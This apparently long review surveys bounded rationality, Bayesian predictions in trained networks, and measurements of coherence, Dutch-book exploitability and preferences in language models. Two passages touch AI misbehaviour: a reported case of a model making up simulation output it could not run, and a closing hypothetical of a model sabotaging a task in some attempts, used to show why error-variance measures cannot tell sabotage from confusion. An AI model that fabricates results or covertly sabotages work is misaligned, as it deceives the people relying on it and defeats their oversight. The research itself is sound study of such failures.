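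Training might find a good program without anyone working it out. Russell and Subramanian prove that this can happen for agents that run a sequence of learned rules. If each rule is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and the estimates of the rules' quality are accurate to within 0.01, the whole program is probably within 0.04 of the bounded optimum. Their theorem assumes that each episode is a separate problem and that the rules come from a class with a known learning guarantee. It does not cover large neural networks, whose training proceeds by small improvements and may stop at a program far from the best. Researchers need experiments to find out how close networks come to ideal predictions.

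### Is there a precise theory of rationality?

In *Realism about rationality* (2018), Richard Ngo doubted that any simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general. He suspected that rationality is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Momentum is mass times velocity and obeys exact laws. Fitness is also real, but it depends on so many details of an organism and its surroundings that no short formula gives it. Ngo did not count AIXI as a counterexample, for the same reason that he would not count physics as a simple and powerful description of biology.

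Bounded optimality partly supports him. Its definition is exact, but the best program depends on the machine and the environment, and Russell and Subramanian themselves expect that its details may be "rather arcane".

Vanessa Kosoy replied that the outlook Ngo criticized is mostly right. One argument for this view is that human brains evolved for life as hunter-gatherers but can also do quantum physics, which suggests that intelligence involves some general method that a theory could describe. Another is that even fitness can be studied theoretically, since population genetics makes exact calculations about how genes spread without a formula for what makes an animal fit. Rohin Shah thought the important question was how precise such theories can become, and he doubted that they would be precise enough to support long chains of reasoning about real systems.

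Critch and Krueger (2020) write in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that a working predictive theory of bounded rationality would make it unnecessary to run any machine learning experiment whose outcome it already predicted. This consequence could serve as a test of such a theory. They knew of no satisfactory axioms for one. They regard logical induction, in which a reasoner keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical sentences, as progress, but note that it sets no upper limit on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires.

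A theory like this would also help people work out what an agent wants. If a student with an excellent memory fails an exam, we may suspect that the student did not try hard, but we would not infer this about a student who reads slowly and forgets a lot. Similarly, an AI system's mistakes are evidence about its goals only if we know what it could have computed. Critch and Krueger are unsure whether the theory would make AI safer overall, because it would also speed up AI development.

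Bounded optimality passes their test for the agent with three rules, because anyone can calculate that agent's reward without running it. For large networks, the best predictions so far come from curves fitted to earlier experiments. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final training loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The prediction saved OpenAI some experiments, but the curve did not come from a theory of rationality, and it predicted average error rather than goals or behaviour. Epiplexity does not yet pass the test, because researchers estimate it by training the network.

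## Experiments that compare small trained networks with Bayesian predictions

Researchers can often calculate what an ideal Bayesian would predict at every step of an artificial task, so they can predict much more than the average error of a small network trained on it. These experiments provide evidence on three claims, listed from best to least supported: that a trained network matches the Bayesian ideal on tasks like those in its training, that it departs from the ideal where a theory of its limits predicts, and that either pattern continues on unfamiliar tasks or in large models.

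### Why the lowest loss requires Bayesian predictions

Suppose developers train a network $\rho$ to predict sequences from many tasks. For each training sequence, they pick a task $\nu$ with probability $w(\nu)$, let it generate a sequence $x$, and charge the network a log loss of $-\log_2 \rho(x)$ bits. Taken together, the sequences follow the mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu$, so the average loss is

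$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \xi}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{\rho(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \xi}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x)}\right] + D(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the relative entropy, which is 0 if $\rho = \xi$ and positive otherwise. The network therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only if it makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian whose hypotheses are the training tasks and whose prior for each task is how often it came up in training.

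For example, suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 40% of the time. The best first prediction is a 65% chance of heads. After one head, the odds favour the first coin by 9 to 4, so the best prediction rises to about 74.6%. After one tail, it falls to about 47.1%. A network with the lowest possible loss gives these numbers even though nobody programmed Bayes' theorem into it.

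The argument assumes that the network can compute the mixture's predictions and that training finds the right weights. If pseudorandom generators exist, for example, no fast network could match an ideal Bayesian at predicting their output. The experiments avoid this problem because researchers must calculate the Bayesian answer to compare a network with it, so they tend to choose tasks on which limited computation matters least.

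### Networks that match the ideal

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on 14 families of tasks. In ten of these, the network predicted random quantities, such as the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were bandit problems, in which it chose repeatedly between two arms with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The network's weights stayed fixed within an episode, so it could adapt only through its memory.

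After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents. In the bandit problems, they had therefore learned when to give up immediate reward in order to explore. Ten training runs on each family converged to much the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained network and the Bayesian agent. They trained another network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs. Translating the trained network's states into Bayesian ones worked well, but translating in the other direction often did not. A likely reason is that the Bayesian agent only counts results, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state, whereas the trained network may also record their order. In that case, one Bayesian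 state corresponds to several network states, and it doesn't contain the information needed to determine which one is right.

How closely a trained network matches the Bayesian ideal depends on what its training rewards. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to this kind of training that produced agents that, unlike Bayes-optimal agents, are sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

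In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues extended this approach towards Solomonoff's theory by training networks on the output of programs run on universal Turing machines. Their results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data. But Solomonoff's universal mixture can't be computed exactly, so nobody can measure how far a network's predictions are from it.

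Recent tests have returned to tasks with exact answers, using transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses sequences that each reveal a new code, one pair at a time. The code gives every symbol a replacement and never uses the same replacement twice. If there are 20 symbols and the network has seen 12 pairs, eight replacements remain equally likely for the next symbol, so the correct uncertainty is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. On 2,000 codes absent from its training data, a transformer with 2.67 million parameters was off by an average of 0.003 bits. The paper overstates this result by calling it "near machine precision", since an error of that size only puts the total difference between the network's probabilities and the correct ones below 3%.

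A Bayesian also has to infer what kind of rule it is facing. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested this with codes that sometimes run both ways, so that if A stands for B, then B stands for A. With 20 symbols, an arbitrary code that sends A to B has a 1 in 19 chance of sending B to A, so seeing both pairs multiplies the odds of a two-way code by 19. The uncertainty of a transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.01 bits of an ideal Bayesian's, even when the symbols changed meaning in every episode. The transformer also distinguished two-way codes from codes that run in cycles of three, with an average error below 0.001 in its probabilities. Neither of these classes contains the other, so a preference for the narrower class does not explain the result.

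These tests used new codes from the same distribution as the training codes. The results are strong evidence that small transformers can match Bayesian predictions on that distribution, at least for problems whose exact answer takes little computation.

### When networks memorize and when they generalize

The log-loss argument implies that a trained network will match the predictor with the lowest training loss, but networks often don't. Suppose a transformer learns to predict balls drawn from urns, each with its own mix of eight colours, and every training sequence comes from one of $D$ urns. The predictor with the lowest loss is a "memorizing" one, which weights each of the $D$ urns by how well it fits the balls drawn so far. A "generalizing" predictor starts by treating all possible mixes as equally likely. After 5 red balls in 16 draws, it gives red a probability of $(5+1)/(16+8)$, or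 25%, whichever urns were in the training data. It does worse than the memorizing predictor on the training urns but better on new ones.

Allan Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers trained on enough different regression problems behave like the generalizing predictor, and they called this behavior non-Bayesian. In other experiments, networks generalized at first and then began to memorize with more training.

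Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both findings by limits on learning. They treat a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights given by

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the other predictor's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two predictors. Since true complexity is uncomputable, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote a program for each predictor, compressed it together with its data, and used the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor has to store every urn, so its file grows with $D$.

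Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As $N$ grows, the loss term catches up and the network starts to memorize. The two are equally likely at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\, \Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity penalty would make the change take four times as long. With enough different tasks, the change might not happen within any practical amount of training.

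The formula has three free parameters: $\alpha$ reflects how inefficiently the network uses its data, $\beta$ how strongly it favours simple predictors, and $\gamma$ the scale of the loss term. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression and a classification problem, with 4 to 4,096 training tasks. They also varied the width of the networks, the length of the sequences and the dimension of the problems. This gave 72 grids, each covering combinations of training length and number of tasks. For each grid, they fitted the parameters on 80% of the combinations and held back the other 20%. An earlier approach, which fits a separate weight for every combination, could need more than 900 parameters per grid.

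| Task | Agreement with the network's predictions | Correlation between predicted and measured closeness to memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

These figures are averages over all the grids. Wurgaft and colleagues call the match almost perfect for both the fitted and the held-out combinations.

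The formula fails when its limits are removed. Without $\beta$, the prior is the universal prior, proportional to $2^{-K}$, which penalizes complexity far more heavily than the networks do. If $\alpha$ is left out, the formula predicts that networks memorize much sooner than they do. An ideal Bayesian with Solomonoff's prior would therefore be a poor model of these networks. The fitted value of $\beta$ also fell as the networks got wider, which fits the idea that a larger network can more easily implement a complicated solution.

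Testing on held-out combinations gives some protection against choosing the costs to suit the behaviour, but those combinations came from the same grids as the fitted ones. A harder test was to predict when networks would start to memorize as the number of tasks grew. The time before memorization began grew faster than the number of tasks, as the formula predicts. The test took up to 10 million training steps, and in the last two cases the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than predicted.

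Wurgaft and colleagues also did some fitting after the fact. In three classification conditions, they multiplied the size of the generalizing program by 5 because the compressed files did not reflect how readily the networks memorized a few items. Many networks stopped short of full memorization, which the formula does not allow. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped in some runs, but in one case the effect largely disappeared when the warm-up at the start of training went from 500 steps to 5,000. The account leaves out the earliest part of training, before either predictor describes the network well. The researchers also chose the two candidate predictors themselves.

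Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a theory of networks' limits can predict where they depart from the Bayesian ideal. Whether the result still counts as Bayesian depends partly on the definition. A network that generalizes is not optimal for its training tasks, but Wurgaft and colleagues argue that it is approximately optimal for a learner that prefers simple solutions and uses its data inefficiently.

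### Belief states inside transformers

Other researchers look for Bayesian updating in a network's internal activity. They train transformers on symbol sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit symbols. An ideal observer sees only the symbols and keeps a probability for each hidden state. With three hidden states, each possible set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and every new symbol moves the observer's belief to another point.

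*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that the same arrangement of points appears in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. A simple linear map can recover the arrangement. The residual stream holds more information than predicting the next symbol requires, because two different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols.

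An ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, with each belief depending on the one before. A transformer's attention mechanism instead uses all the earlier symbols at once and adds up a contribution from each. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) modifies the equations for ideal prediction to account for this difference. The modified equations predict in detail which earlier symbols the network attends to and how it arranges its internal representations. The paper describes attention as partial Bayesian inference carried out in parallel.

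This limit comes from the network's architecture, whereas the limits Wurgaft and colleagues describe concern how networks learn. Piotrowski and colleagues studied one manageable family of hidden Markov models, so it is not yet clear how far the same equations apply to language.

### Small errors and rare tasks

A network that is nearly perfect on its training distribution can still be very wrong about a rare task. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves how large the error can be. Suppose a network's loss is 0.1 bits per sequence above the minimum, and a particular opening appears in one training sequence in 1,000. The network could give a probability of 1/2 to each of the next 100 binary symbols after that opening, however predictable they are. Each of these predictions adds at most 1 bit to the loss on that sequence, so the average loss rises by at most $100/1{,}000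 = 0.1$ bits. But on a task that always starts with that opening, the network would do no better than guessing for 100 steps.

If the excess loss is $\varepsilon$, the extra prediction error on a task with prior weight $w$ can be as large as about $\varepsilon/w$. For a universal mixture, this limit grows exponentially with the task's complexity. Averaged over tasks in their training proportions, the extra error is only about $\varepsilon$. If the mix of tasks changes so that none is more than $C$ times as common as before, the total error is at most roughly $\log C + C\varepsilon$. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models can do well on benchmarks and badly on rare problems, and they see it as a reason to add training data for rare tasks that matter.

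The exact Bayesian in the log-loss argument avoids this problem because its total error on a task is at most $\log(1/w)$. The theorem shows how badly a near-perfect network could do, but not that trained networks usually fail this way, and it gives no guarantee for a task that had no weight in training. The experiments do little to fill this gap. Mikulik and colleagues show that networks trained on 20-step episodes still do well at 30 steps, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from the training tasks.

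### The martingale test

Nobody can write down the mixture of tasks in a large language model's training data, so a direct comparison with the ideal is impossible. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayesian prediction instead. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian's forecast for the next observation must equal its forecast for any later one:

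$$P(x_{n+1} = x \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_{n+k} = x \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Data that a predictor makes up from its own forecast should not change that forecast on average, because it contains no new information. This is the martingale property. In the example with two coins, the chance of heads starts at 65%. If the predictor makes up a first toss from this forecast, its next forecast is 74.6% with probability 0.65 and 47.1% with probability 0.35, which average to 65%.

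Falck and colleagues tested whether language models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 make Bayesian predictions by having them continue a series of random results. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most of the models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures became more common when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian reference under other settings. For some models, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, is not Bayesian.

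Falck and colleagues note that the models may fail on long continuations simply because they lose track of the task. A model with a 1% chance of losing track at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100, so the researchers give more weight to short continuations. The test also assumes that the order of the data does not matter, which is rarely true of ordinary text. A Bayesian that had learned from the internet might reasonably suspect that a series of numbers would start to drift, and its forecasts would then fail the test. The failures therefore show that these models do not treat the data as a statistician would, but not that they depart from the mixture in their training data.

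TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, is a fairer test because its developers train it on artificial datasets to imitate Bayesian predictions. It also fails to meet the condition, though apparently by less. *TabMGP* (2025) reports that TabPFN does not strictly meet even a relaxed version, and suggests limited numerical precision as a possible cause. *PFN-TS* (2026) states that neither TabPFN nor a similar system called TabICL meets the exact condition, though weaker conditions may be enough for practical use. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports tests of such networks in which the average uncertainty fell slightly over the first few made-up observations and then stayed stable.

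Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact test, but argue for measuring how much the failures increase prediction loss. Suppose the Bayesian probability is 0.60, and a model gives 0.55 when it sees the examples in one order and 0.65 in another. The average is exactly right, but the model's sensitivity to order adds about 0.008 bits of loss per prediction. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected excess loss is always the sum of the loss from error in the averaged prediction and the loss from using a single order instead of averaging.

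After 256 examples, and with a small correction to prevent probabilities near zero, the total excess loss for coin tosses was 0.020 bits with the smaller of two Qwen2.5 language models and 0.011 bits with the larger. For symbols with four possible values, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These losses are small, but after this many examples a program that just used the observed frequencies would usually be even closer to the Bayesian answer. The comparison is more informative with few examples, when raw frequencies give a probability of zero to anything that has not yet appeared. In that case, the models were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the frequencies.

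Low loss on the next observation is enough when only the next prediction matters, but not for judging whether more data would help. A 50% forecast for a coin flip could reflect strong evidence that the coin is fair or no evidence about the coin at all, and only later forecasts distinguish the two cases. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) shows that agents that ignore this difference make worse decisions about what to explore. It also finds that a common way of building order-independence into transformers only partly achieves it and performs worse than the standard design.

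Dalal and colleagues also gave their code problems to large language models. The models' predictions moved in the right direction as evidence came in, but their calibration was about 55 times worse than the small transformer's. Dalal and colleagues consider this figure rough, because they could see only the large models' most likely answers and took few samples. The small transformer had trained on exactly these problems, so the gap shows only that success in a purpose-built test does not automatically carry over to larger models, not that they are worse at Bayesian reasoning in general.

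## Measurements of coherence and exploitability in large language models

Anyone can check whether a large language model's answers are consistent with each other, even before the events they concern have happened, whereas nobody can calculate what an ideal Bayesian would predict from the model's training data. But a failed check doesn't identify the cause. The model may have no settled view, the wording of the question may have changed its answer, or it may have drawn one answer at random from several it could have given.

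### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the Dutch book theorem to measure the coherence of a model's probabilities. They showed the model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range or combination of ranges. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations created four ranges, which gave 14 events, such as "below −1" or "not between 0 and 1". They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

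Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it does not. A bookie stakes $b_i$ on each event, with negative numbers for bets against it. The largest profit the bookie can guarantee is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The minimum picks the outcome that is worst for the bookie, and the maximum picks the best set of bets with a total stake of at most 1. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly when there are few outcomes. Checking coherence is NP-hard in general, but one day's return has only four possible outcomes.

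In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. A bookie can exploit this by buying a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and selling a third of a ticket on the last. The payouts always cancel, so the bookie gains 0.0334/3, or about 0.011. This gain equals the smallest adjustment that restores coherence, which is to raise each of the first two forecasts by 0.011 and lower the third by 0.011.

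Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, with an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.1994. Making Mistral's 14 forecasts coherent would have required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. Rounding can account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

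The other models fell in between, including several mid-2026 models such as Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. So newer models were no more coherent on this test than an open model about a year older. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning setting, which may explain part of the difference. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but accuracy varied far less between models than coherence did.

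Nobody could have collected these profits, because the forecasts were not offers to trade. An agent that traded on them could protect itself by charging more for a ticket than it would pay. On a day with the average profit, an agent using GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts would be safe if it bought $1 tickets at 0.21 cents below its forecast and sold them at 0.21 cents above. With Mistral Small 3.2, the margin would have to be about 20 cents each way, which would leave few bets worth making.

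### Linked questions, prompts and sampling

Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, including joint events in which each stock's return falls in a given range. Adding the joint events raised the bookie's average profit by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower the profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. Every set contained the four ranges for stock A and four joint events. In "linked" sets, the joint events covered every way stock A could end up in one range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In "dispersed" sets, each joint event involved a different range for stock A, so this constraint did not apply. The linked sets gave about 0.0010 more profit. A similar comparison across two days gave 0.0021 more.

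The wording of the prompt mattered too. The table shows how various changes affected GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence on the same 14 events.

| Change | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Ask about all 14 events in one prompt | Falls almost to the level of rounding error |
| Ask about each event together with its opposite | Falls |
| Add a count of past returns in each range | Falls |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Falls slightly |
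| Name the company | Rises somewhat |
| Add a news headline about the company | Rises a lot |
| Tell the model to start from the counts and then use its judgement | Rises a lot |
| Add "my gut says the probability is around 70%" | Rises a lot, among the largest increases |

Even a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and the worst irrelevant remarks increased incoherence about tenfold. A small shift in each answer is enough to produce a tenfold increase. If the user's guess of 70% pulls every forecast a tenth of the way towards 0.70, the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which had added up to 1, now add up to 1.04. A bookie who sells half a ticket on each at those prices gains 0.02, about ten times the original average.

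Random sampling explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated each question five times, 95% of the answers were the same every time, so averaging had little noise to remove. The model can also give almost perfectly coherent forecasts when it is given all the events together. Its incoherence comes mainly from answering related questions separately, which is how most users would ask them.

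### Fitting the text exactly

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers bookies who can bet on only a small set of related claims at a time. The most such a bookie can be sure of winning equals the largest violation of coherence within any one of these sets. For a fixed set size, a computer can check all the sets in polynomial time.

Beliefs can pass this check and still be incoherent. Suppose three people each vote for one of two candidates, and a model gives each pair a 0.9 probability of having voted differently. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, so a bookie limited to two claims can't guarantee a profit. But at most two of the three pairs can differ, so a bookie who sells the model a third of a ticket on each pair collects 0.90 and pays out at most 0.67.

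Dragonevskiy also proves that a model can fit its training text exactly and still give incoherent answers across contexts. Suppose that people who believe a claim wrote 80% of the training text in one style and 20% of the text in another, and that people who deny it wrote the rest. The best predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.80 after a prompt in the first style and 0.20 after a prompt in the second. If the model trades at these probabilities, someone can buy a ticket from it for $0.20 that pays $1 if the claim is true, sell the ticket back for $0.80, and gain $0.60 either way. More data or a larger model would not remove the incoherence, because these are the correct probabilities for the text.

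One could defend the model on the grounds that style is evidence about the author. Dragonevskiy accepts that it is, but replies that a user's choice of style or language is not evidence about the claim itself. The log-loss argument for small networks has the same limit, because a network can predict text as a perfect Bayesian would without making coherent forecasts about the world.

Experiments on four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, gave mixed results. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance that the project would be moot if every model's median incoherence within a single question format was below 0.05, and all four medians were. Later analysis found more incoherence between formats. When one format asked in Russian and another in English, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.021 to 0.151 per unit staked. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was coherent about capital cities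 but not about the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers, which it knew less well.

A model can score low on incoherence even if it is guessing, because it passes the test by confidently answering "yes" to a claim and "no" to its negation. Qwen2.5-7B was almost certain of most of its answers, including many about invented objects. The measuring method can also fail. Dragonevskiy discarded one run because an answer option shared its first token with the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers.

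Training can reduce this kind of incoherence. Dragonevskiy penalized a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the profit a bookie could make by betting against it. In an early version, some runs became coherent by giving every claim a probability of 0.5. Adding a penalty for wrong answers about known facts largely prevented this. The median incoherence between claims and their negations then fell from 0.237 to 0.0015, and the average profit from differences between formats fell from 0.097 to 0.041. Accuracy on new facts was about the same as after ordinary training. At 7 billion parameters the method was less stable, and one of four runs lost much of its accuracy.

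### Updating with more computation

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found that coherence depends on whether a model can see its earlier answers. They asked three models about future events and checked whether the answers followed three rules: the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive events add up to 1, a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. When each question had its own chat, the answers broke the rule in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. These figures show how often a Dutch book exists but not how much it would earn.

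They then tested whether models update correctly on evidence. In a game called ProteinWorld, a model must identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the prior probabilities and the exact chances of every experimental result, so there is a correct posterior after each experiment. The model chooses six experiments, one at a time, and states its probabilities after each. Because the classes and experiments are fictional, the model can't recall the answer.

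Without a reasoning mode, all five open models that Filbry and colleagues tested soon departed from Bayes' theorem. By the end, they gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. Nobody was betting against the models, so this shortfall came entirely from their poor updates and choices.

Three of the models had a reasoning mode, and letting them reason before answering removed most of their error. They came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian agent. Most of the remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. The models' weights had not changed, so much of the earlier failure came from using too little computation.

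In a harder version, no simple formula gives the chances of each result, and reasoning alone was not enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it had no way to run one, it sometimes made up the output. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent. These results come from only 40 games in five invented worlds, and the prompts supplied every probability needed, whereas a scientist usually has to estimate those probabilities too.

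### Do the models have stable preferences?

The simplest test of preferences is to look for cycles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, had ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models make 60,000 choices between gambles. Since a model may choose differently each time, they tested two definitions of transitivity that allow for randomness. The first requires that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least half the time. The second requires the model's choices to be consistent with drawing a complete ranking at random each time and following it. For example, if a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the second definition requires it to pick A over C at least 60% of the time.

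Song and colleagues found substantial evidence of a violation in only 11 of 600 tests. All 11 involved models with chat or instruction training, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave prizes with a dollar sign and chances as percentages, so the prompt format seems to have mattered as well as the model.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a broader test to 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and fitted a utility with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome. The probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is then

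$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For example, if the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should prefer the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted such utilities better and had more decisive preferences. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

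The order of the options complicates this conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. Option order can't explain the whole result, because larger models had stronger preferences even after this averaging. But the utilities describe a model's average over both orders, which may differ from the answer a user sees to a single prompt.

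In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured the effect of position separately. They asked 12 models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks, and to answer with a single letter. All 12 avoided investments that had both lower average returns and higher risk. The table gives some of the other scores, where 1 is perfect.

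| Model | No cycles | Treats identical options alike | Ignores an inferior third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

When two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one position or label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias costs nothing, because both choices lead to the same investment. A counterparty could in principle turn it into a money pump by choosing the order of the options and charging a tiny fee for each swap, but their study did not test this. The cycle scores in the table use answers corrected for position.

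Adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. This cannot happen under Ortega and Braun's formula if the utilities, the default and $\beta$ stay the same. Models usually still ranked the original two in the same order, so the change affected their choice mainly when those two were close.

All 12 models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Suppose one investment returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. According to the fitted utilities, Qwen 3 8B would prefer the second and Ministral 3 8B the first. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk-aversion parameter of 0.0045 and then measured 0.00456 on new choices. So a model can have a measurable and fairly consistent preference that its developers can easily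 replace.

The models made all these investment choices by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. Because reasoning improved belief updating so much, it might also change the models' preferences.

### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in a different sense, for the share of a model's error that varies from one attempt to the next. They ask each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

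$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no variance. Dividing variance by total error gives the share of a model's error that is random. Unlike a Dutch book test, this measure requires a known correct answer. By design, it includes variation from sampling and, on some tasks, from using different examples in the prompt.

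Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. A larger share of the error was random on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a larger share of their error was random. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share, so the result does not show that allowing more reasoning makes a model more erratic. An attempt may run long because the model's reasoning has already become confused.

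Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less random than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the random share of the errors, but it barely helped with GPT-OSS-120B's incoherent forecasts because they were nearly the same every time.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The measurements support this only weakly, because an error can be purposeful without happening every time. Suppose a model sabotages a task in the same way in 20% of attempts and completes it correctly in the rest. With squared error, the squared bias is 0.08 and the variance is 0.32, so 80% of the error counts as random. If the failures were instead split evenly among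 four different mistakes, the random share would be 87.5%. To tell sabotage from confusion, researchers would have to examine what the model did in the failed attempts.
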